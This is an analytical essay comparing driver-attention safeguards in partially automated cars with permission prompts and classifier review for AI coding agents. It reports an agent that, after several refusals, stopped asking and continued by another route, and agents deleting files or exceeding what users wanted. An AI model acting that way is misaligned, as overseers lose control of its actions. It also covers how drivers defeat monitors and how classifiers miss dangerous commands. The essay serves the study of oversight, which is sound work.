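David Harkey, the president of IIHS, which funded the analysis, said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if you train people to believe that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do". Drivers learn whatever behaviour the car measures, because that behaviour stops the alerts.

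Mueller and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same results. If drivers can learn the limits of a lax safeguard within a week or so, they can presumably learn those of a stricter one. They suggest that reminders could begin earlier and escalate faster, leaving less time for other activities. They also suggest that the sequence could adapt to each driver, based on how many alerts the driver has had, how far those alerts escalated and what the driver did once they stopped. Somebody who gets 80 reminders an hour and lets go of the wheel after each one would then face consequences sooner, even if no single alert escalated.

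This would probably stop people from exploiting a fixed timer, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it, and it is less clear whether it would make people watch the road. A stricter torque check teaches people to apply torque more often. In the Volvo study, the group with the most insistent warnings to hold the wheel was distracted for about a third of its driving time, although that group differed from the others in several ways. Stricter checks help most when the behaviour they measure is close to the attention the designer wants, which is one reason to monitor drivers' eyes instead of their hands.

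### Inputs that require thought

Another option is to make the input harder to give without thinking. In 1999 the NTSB recommended a "cognitive alerter", which a driver can't reset by reflex, for US locomotives without a system that automatically keeps trains apart. The Federal Railroad Administration had already declined to act on an earlier recommendation. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015) reports that the NTSB was still making urgent recommendations that year to help ensure that ordinary alerters worked as intended.

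*Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* compared a conventional alerter with a simple thinking task. Each person used the alerter in one session and the task in the other, and sessions lasted four or eight hours. With the thinking task, people's eyes were closed less of the time at night, and they reacted faster during the day. This is encouraging, but both results reflect general alertness, and a wide-awake driver can still miss a signal while thinking about something else.

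Researchers have tried a similar idea in cars, using spoken prompts that the driver has to answer. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025) describes two simulator experiments in which people heard prompts about driving, prompts about everyday matters or no prompts. Participants were free to do other things in the first experiment, and the researchers paid them to solve demanding anagrams in the second.

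According to AlphaGalileo, a science news service that carried the same announcement, people in the first experiment took over most promptly when the prompts were about driving, but even unrelated conversation was better than none. In the second, everyone did worse, and the prompts made virtually no difference.

Prompts about driving may work better because people have to look at the road to answer them. A question such as how many lorries are ahead is hard to answer from habit. But the second experiment suggests that such prompts stop helping when the overseer is absorbed in something else, which is when they are most needed. That is discouraging for permission prompts, which often reach people who are busy with other work.

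### The Autopilot recall

The Tesla study used software from 2021 and 2022. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot's attention check didn't use it at the time. Tesla has since changed the check, partly under pressure from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the investigation that led to this. The agency examined 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as too little information or another driver being at fault, which left 467. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. The other 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse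 appeared to play a part, and concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that allowed drivers to do too much.

These figures don't give a crash rate, and a better attention check wouldn't have prevented all 467 crashes. The 211 frontal collisions are the clearest evidence of inattention, but some of the others may have been due more to confusion about the controls or to wet roads.

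Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) accepts that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, but adds that the company didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update. As NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out, it had five parts:

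- an optional way to turn on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, meant to make it clearer when automatic steering has switched off
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and other traffic controls away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the car repeatedly forces out of Autopilot
- larger and higher alerts on some models

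The suspension is the most relevant to timed nudging. A driver could receive a strike for frequent warnings as well as for letting one escalate, so in principle nudging the wheel just in time could now lead to a penalty. Suspension also lasts much longer than the old lockout, which ended with the drive.

NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. On the day it closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to assess the remedy (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already identified 20 crashes involving updated cars, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override of the steering. Twenty crashes among two million cars over only a few months can't show whether the update reduced the risk.

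In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began between the updated and older software. A driver who blocked the camera might therefore have faced much the same timer as before the update. The agency also objected that owners had to opt in to the single-pull setting and could reverse it, even while driving.

By July 2025, Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of the cars, or 98.6%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion on whether drivers pay more attention after the update, and there seems to be no public study that compares their behaviour before and after it.

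Some drivers evidently still get past the checks. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is, and some may be staged. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a letter to the transportation secretary. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers who use sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

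## Cameras and sensors that check attention

A driver can nudge a steering wheel without looking up, so carmakers have added cameras that monitor the driver's face. Gaze is a much closer measure of attention than steering-wheel movement, but cameras only detect where the eyes are pointing, and a driver can watch a hazard approach without realising they need to act.

### What the sensors measure

*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) describes a camera system that works even when the driver is steering without automation. An infrared camera above the central screen tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the software classifies the driver as distracted, the car beeps three times and displays a message to look at the road. To detect drowsiness, the software measures how long the driver's eyes stay closed and what share of the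 time they are closed.

If a system can't find the eyes, it can estimate gaze from head position, but then it may miss a driver who glances down at a phone while facing forward. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK transport department, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) list sunglasses, bright sunlight and a steering wheel that blocks the camera's view among the common problems. Drivers can also buy "privacy" glasses online that defeat eye tracking. Even in a simulator, the eye tracker in *Adaptive automation* worked less well for some people than for others.

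Drivers have good reasons to look at their mirrors and instruments, so a single glance away from the road is weak evidence of inattention. Monitoring systems usually look for one long glance or a series of short ones. A supplier told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found a two-second limit annoying. Carsten and colleagues prefer three seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres, but carmakers were pressing for a longer limit.

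These rules can also classify distracted people as attentive. People whose minds are wandering or who are doing a demanding mental task tend to stare straight ahead and look around less, so a system that treats looking at the road as attention would give them a high score. Carmakers told a European Commission working group that current technology couldn't detect this kind of distraction.

Hand sensors have improved too. A touch sensor in the rim responds much faster than a torque sensor, which needs time to detect whether someone is resisting the wheel. One manufacturer says its touch sensor can distinguish a full grip from a fingertip in under half a second. That should spare drivers many of the reminders Autopilot gave people who were already holding the wheel.

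### False alarms and missed lapses

A shorter time limit catches more lapses but also interrupts more drivers who are paying attention. Suppose a system judges a driver every ten seconds, catches 90% of lapses and wrongly flags 1% of attentive intervals. A driver inattentive 5% of the time gets about 16 correct alerts an hour and three or four false ones. A driver inattentive only 0.5% of the time gets about two correct alerts and still gets three or four false ones, so the more careful driver has more reason to think the system is useless.

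In September 2024, Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with DriverFocus. Among those who had received a distraction alert in the past month, 43% said that most or all of their alerts came when they weren't distracted. But 51% said they had been looking away from the road when most or all of their alerts came. Many supposed false alarms probably met DriverFocus's criteria for distraction. Drivers often said they had been changing lanes, or adjusting the navigation, radio or heating. DriverFocus gives no distraction alerts while the indicator is on, so the researchers suspect that many of the lane changers hadn't indicated.

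Some alerts seem to have been errors. Drivers who said they were rarely or never looking away when alerted most often reported shifting in their seat or touching their face, which can hide the eyes from the camera.

Only 9% of users recalled a time when the system could have alerted them but didn't. This is weak evidence that the system rarely misses lapses, because someone absorbed in a phone is unlikely to notice a missing alert. Some false alarms may be worth accepting. Of the 1,163 people who had received a drowsiness alert, 81% had been alerted at least once when they didn't feel drowsy, but 12% had been alerted when they were about to fall asleep.

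Most owners tolerated the alerts. Although 44% found them annoying, 87% kept the system on for most or all drives, and 70% wanted it in their next car. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) suggests starting with a vibration and adding sound only if the driver keeps looking away. However, only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and 69% of respondents were over 60. Older people tend to drive distracted less often, so younger drivers might get more alerts and like them less.

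### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road is enough. They put 106 Volvo employees in a car that drove itself around a test track for half an hour, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

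The first 30 people received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. For this group, the car braked by itself.

The other 76 people had to avoid the obstacle themselves. They received reminders if they looked away too long, for example after a single glance of 3.4 seconds. An experimenter in the back seat watched their eyes on video and triggered the reminders, so the study tested the effect of good monitoring rather than the accuracy of a camera. Sixteen people read about the car's limitations in a short manual, while the other 60 were told in a training session that the car wouldn't detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

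The reminders made drivers look at the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the obstacle, drivers who received reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the group without reminders. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the obstacle.

| Instructions and reminders | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to look at the road | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Training, reminders to look at the road | 7 of 30 (23%) |
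| Training, reminders to look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Most of the people who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) report in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* that 95% of them had expected the automation to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise. They seem to have been influenced more by half an hour of faultless driving than by the training.

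Among the 60 people who had the training, six of the nine who glanced away from the road in the last five seconds crashed, compared with ten of the 51 who kept watching. If everyone had kept watching and crashed at the same rate as those 51, there would have been about 12 crashes instead of 16. This rough calculation assumes that the glances caused the extra crashes, but it suggests that even perfect gaze monitoring would have prevented only about a quarter of the crashes.

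Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time each driver's response. Drivers who crashed were generally slower at every stage, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Drivers showed surprise earlier at the balloon car than at the smaller rubbish bag, but they didn't take hold of the wheel or steer any earlier.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found that, in a simulator, people using hands-off partial automation made their first manoeuvre later than people driving manually and had less time left before a collision. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at the hazards.

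Drivers' mistaken expectations plausibly explain the test-track crashes, but the setting probably exaggerated the problem. The drivers were on a closed track with experimenters in the car, and hitting a rubbish bag isn't very frightening. Two of the five people who crashed after reading only the manual said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, when "I trusted the car" was an easy way to explain a crash. None of the experiments included people driving manually, so it's unclear how many crashes were due to automation.

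Monitoring might still help identify people who aren't ready. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise a further analysis of the same drivers in the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they spent little time looking at the road, stared too fixedly at its centre or were slow to respond to reminders. A car could use these patterns to intervene earlier, though researchers would first have to check that the patterns predict crashes in other drivers.

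### Eyes, hands and consequences

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel as well as watch the road didn't reduce crashes in this study. Among the trained drivers, 30% crashed with the requirement and 23% without it. The groups were small, so the results are compatible with effects ranging from a decrease of about 16 percentage points in the share who crashed to an increase of 29. Every driver also had gaze reminders, so the experiment didn't test monitoring the hands alone.

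Holding the wheel may also help by making it harder to use a phone or eat. Carsten and colleagues conclude that partial automation increases distraction and that hands-off driving makes it worse. Their evidence includes a US survey in which 38% of people using a Nissan system that shared the steering with them said they had never received an inattention warning, compared with 10% of people using General Motors' hands-off system. But that difference doesn't show which drivers were more attentive, because a system that detects more lapses also gives more warnings, and the owners may have differed too. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* cites research suggesting that hands-free systems may be equally safe if they monitor gaze.

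Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, tested 25 drivers in a prototype and found that they complied with alerts much more when ignoring them had consequences. In earlier experiments for NHTSA, the most effective ways of handing control back to the driver included non-visual signals. But drivers who comply with alerts can still be unprepared for a hazard, as the crashes in Victor's study show.

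### What the ratings and rules demand

Regulators and rating organisations disagree about whether a driver who is watching the road must also hold the wheel.

| Scheme | What it checks | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79, for older approvals | Hands | A visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, a sound after 30, and assisted steering off after 60 |
| UN Regulation 171, for new approvals | Gaze, or head position if the eyes aren't visible | Warnings when the driver stops watching; hands may be off the wheel if the eyes are on the road |
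| EU General Safety Regulation | Distraction, with or without automation | A distraction warning system on new models from July 2024 and on all new vehicles from July 2026 |
| Euro NCAP, a European safety rating | Driver monitoring as a whole | Nothing compulsory; it awards points, with no separate score for detecting hands |
| IIHS, a US safety rating | Eyes, head and hands | For top marks, two types of alert within 10 seconds, a third type or emergency slowing within 20, and slowing within 35 |

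IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) also tests whether drivers can defeat the monitoring. Testers cover the camera with foil, drape thin cloth over the driver's face and strap a weight to the steering wheel. In another test, the driver holds a foam block the size of a phone. To earn top marks for handling an emergency, the car must also call for help and stop the driver from using the automation again during that drive.

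IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Ford's two systems met nearly all the monitoring requirements but didn't detect that the driver's hands were busy with a foam block. BMW's didn't react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver-facing camera. The best-rated system, Lexus Teammate, gave visual and audible alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16.

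A car can earn IIHS's top overall rating without tracking the driver's eyes. A system that detects only the head and hands gets five penalty points, and the top rating allows up to nine. The time limits are also long compared with many emergencies. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in ten seconds, whereas the drivers in Victor's study had three seconds after the car in front swerved. The limits can discourage long periods of inattention, but they can't protect a driver who looks away just as an emergency begins.

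The ratings still have limited influence on carmakers. The criteria for the 2026 IIHS safety awards don't include them (IIHS, 2026), though Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award* reports that the institute plans to add standards for monitoring driver attention.

### Evidence from real roads

No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that camera monitoring reduces crashes, or to compare how distracted the same drivers are with and without it. In the Subaru survey, 63% of users agreed that the system helped them avoid distractions, and 19% believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash. Users can't easily know what would have happened without the alert, so these figures are better evidence that they value the system than that it works.

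IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial driving automation in general prevents collisions. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan vehicles that had been on the road for years, so those data don't cover the newest monitoring systems.

Gaze monitoring doesn't prevent every crash. The NTSB investigated two fatal collisions in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at motorway speeds. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, which monitors the driver's face and gaze. Two crashes can't show how often the monitoring fails or how many crashes it prevents. A better test would be to switch monitoring on for a random half of a large group of similar cars and compare crashes between the two halves. This is feasible because many cars already have the cameras.

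### What a sensor could detect at a desk

A webcam could detect that an AI agent's overseer had left the desk, fallen asleep or started looking at a phone. The agent could then pause until the overseer was paying attention again. Pausing an agent would be much safer than stopping a car on a motorway, and false alarms would usually waste only a little time.

Telling whether the overseer was supervising well would be much harder, because the right place to look changes with the task. A camera could have recorded Grigorev attentively reading the command that deleted his database. Like the drivers who watched the rubbish bag, he saw the threat but misjudged what would happen next. A log showing that he had never opened the state file would have been more useful than a gaze recording, though opening the file wouldn't have proved that he understood it.

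Timing how long people take to approve changes could catch some careless approvals without a camera. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word change takes 75 seconds to read, so someone who approves it after two seconds can't have read it all. But a 75-second delay doesn't show that they read it carefully, since they may have been doing something else. And if an employer set a minimum reading time, people could learn to wait before clicking, much as drivers learn to nudge the wheel.

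Privacy may be a bigger obstacle at work than in a car. Among 133 Subaru owners who had switched off monitoring in their personal settings and explained why, only 8% (about 11 people) mentioned privacy, while 41% complained of too many alerts. Most owners had set up a profile that lets the camera recognise their face and adjust the seat and mirrors. But people who dislike cameras may have been less likely to answer a survey from the carmaker, and the owners could turn the monitoring off. Employees may not have that choice, and could reasonably worry that a manager would use the recordings to judge their performance. A system that pauses the agent and then discards the video would address much of that worry, but the employer would then lack the kind of record that Uber failed to review before the Tempe crash.

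## Permission prompts for AI agents

A permission prompt removes the time pressure that makes it so hard for drivers to take over from automated cars. It also ensures that someone answers, but that person can approve the request without reading it.

### From request to click

Before an agent runs a command, the software around it compares the command with a set of rules. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it run and an ask rule prompts the user to approve it. If no rule applies, what happens depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and a bypass mode, in which it runs nearly everything without asking.

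Approving a permission prompt is easier than denying it, even before the user gets tired, because approval lets the work resume immediately, while a user who denies the request may have to explain what they want instead.

Refusing a request also achieves less than it seems to, because the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle prompts. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Someone who won't let an agent read a password file may also want to forbid anything that needs the password, but a yes-or-no prompt doesn't let them say so.

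### Why people approve nearly everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In a March article, it reported 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click without reviewing each command.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reviewing permission prompts carefully. If one action in 500 is seriously harmful, a perfect reviewer who refused only the harmful actions would approve 99.8% of requests. Real users refuse more often, presumably because they also turn down harmless commands they consider unnecessary or badly chosen.

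Anthropic's better argument is that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do push back on some requests. But a plan covers the approach to a whole task, which most users will have opinions about, while a single command is often just one step of something the user has already agreed to. Even careful users would therefore reject plans more often than commands, so the comparison can't show how many of the approved commands went unread.

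Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey, in which 107 practitioners answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures are probably worse.

Some of the respondents' reasons for approving requests had little to do with inattention. About 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do little damage, and nearly all were more willing when the agent asked only to read something. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. This is how people should behave if they are weighing the effort of checking against the possible loss. Deadlines are a worse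 reason to approve a request. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

Software that learns from past answers might treat a hundred approvals as permission to approve such actions automatically, when the user gave them because they were tired or in a hurry. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference.

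Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Some of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows every Python command lets an agent write and run any program. About 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

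*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of them. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes damage, because people don't report the sessions in which it caused no trouble. Still, they show that approval fatigue can cause harm even when nobody approves a prompt carelessly, because it can lead people to turn the prompts off.

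### What the prompt leaves out

Someone can also read an entire prompt and still approve a harmful action. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation that is harder to spot. A user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, which the prompt doesn't show.

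They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
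| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Fatigue can't easily explain the 55% in the first row, since people made only 12 decisions and half the requests deserved refusal. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around consequences may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

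Better prompts take longer to read. At these speeds, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the prompt in the first row and 55 minutes with the one in the last. The extra time is reasonable for a few consequential actions but not for every file listing. The best prompt also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89% of violations, and the summary might have falsely reassured a reader about the rest.

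A prompt like this might have helped Grigorev, because a list of what the destroy command was about to delete would have been much more informative than the command itself.

### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed them a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic also ran its automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, on the same commands.

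The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to reconstruct the full table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the classifier both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a person who clicks through prompts is a poor backup for the classifier.

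The gap is too large to be due to chance, but there are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in an article announcing that the classifier would replace prompts by default. The test also used commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, which may favor a classifier designed to catch them.

The testers also had little to lose, because neither the code nor the computer environment was theirs. A paid tester may approve a deletion there that they would never allow on their employer's database. The practitioners in the survey said they were more relaxed in isolated environments, and some testers may have reasoned the same way. The 13.6% could therefore be well below what people catch when their own work is at stake. But knowing about the evaluation might have made the testers more careful than usual.

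The fall from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts looks like approval fatigue, and the vigilance decrement may be part of it. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose when to make the swap at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts could differ from the others. They may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start, or had tasks that produced more routine commands. Randomizing the timing would be an easy way to test whether such differences explain the fall.

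Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that number, we can't tell whether they had stopped reading or had come to require stronger evidence before refusing. The rarity of unsafe requests probably played a part. Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative prompt, but half of their decisions involved an unsafe request, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. The two groups also saw very different requests, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to rarity.

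### When more prompts protect less

If each prompt uses up some of a person's attention, asking about a harmless action makes it more likely that they will miss a harmful one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the person has reviewed, and C is their capacity, the number they can review before their attention starts to drop. After that, their chance of catching a dangerous action falls by s with each request until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but has a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th on.

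Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear ones, and a language model scored most of the unclear ones. Only actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
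| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review was worse than sending about two thirds, whatever the reviewers' capacity. No human took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The assumption about fresh reviewers is also optimistic, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early on. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Such actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so the best share to send for review would probably be far lower there.

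The result also depends on the risk scores being informative. In Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions they see. If the scores couldn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones, sending the reviewer more actions would therefore always catch more dangerous ones on average. Sending fewer helps only when the software can leave out mostly harmless actions.

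A simpler example shows how much there is to gain. Suppose an agent asks about everything, and its tired overseer catches 10% of harmful actions. Another agent asks only about deletions, payments and changes to live systems, which account for 70% of the harmful actions. Its overseer gets few prompts and catches 60% of the harmful actions among them:

0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of all harmful actions caught

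The second agent is much safer, even though 30% of its harmful actions run without review. It would still be safer if the overseer caught only 15% of the harmful actions they reviewed, because the break-even point is 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed 60%, though. If people read the rare prompts only as well as Anthropic's testers read their early ones, they would catch 0.70 × 17%, or about 12% of all harmful actions, slightly less than the 13.6% the testers caught when the agent asked about everything. Reducing the number of prompts is probably not enough unless the remaining ones are also more informative or the person has more reason to read them.

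### Rules that users write in advance

One way to reduce prompts is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

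One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group first chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

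| Who decided | People | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked | Average time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| An AI model, then the user for flagged actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The user's own rules, then the user where a rule said "ask" | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

Yan preregistered the main analysis. People with their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from the group with automatic review was about 14 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

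The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back to them later. Users in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two excessive actions without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Their caution is understandable, since they didn't know what the assistant would try to do and a firm rule might have blocked something they needed.

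It is less clear why they then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. The most cautious people may have used "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but that can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% already includes everything their rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study didn't test this, and people in all three groups felt equally in control.

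The second group offers some evidence on whether fewer prompts lead to better scrutiny. Seven of its ten prompts concerned excessive actions, and people still approved 46% of those actions. They did no better than people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't refute the idea of a limited capacity, but it suggests that people don't automatically answer well-chosen prompts carefully.

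Going beyond a request isn't always harmful. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, and some may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. The study involved no real money or messages. Yan added people to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

### Automatic review by default

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, the classifier reviews actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283. Users can switch back to manual mode, and organisations can turn auto mode off.

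In March, Anthropic described how the system works. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, partly because users can inspect and reverse such edits with version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking, and its second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged.

In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

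Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of which are harmful. At these rates, the system would wrongly block about four harmless actions and catch between one and two harmful ones on average. Most false alarms never reach the user, because the agent sees the reason for the block and tries something else. The system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it. The agent's reason for the destroy command did persuade Grigorev. But the classifier doesn't read the results of commands either, so it might not have detected that the old state file described a live platform.

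In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without wanting it to overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and the remedy in its title, stating explicitly what the agent is authorized to do, fits this problem. An overseer may do more good by saying at the start what the agent is allowed to touch than by approving a hundred commands later. But Yan's participants were reluctant to commit in advance, at least for whole categories of action.

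Even in auto mode, actions covered by an ask rule always go to the user, as do tools that require a human answer and attempts to delete certain critical folders. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

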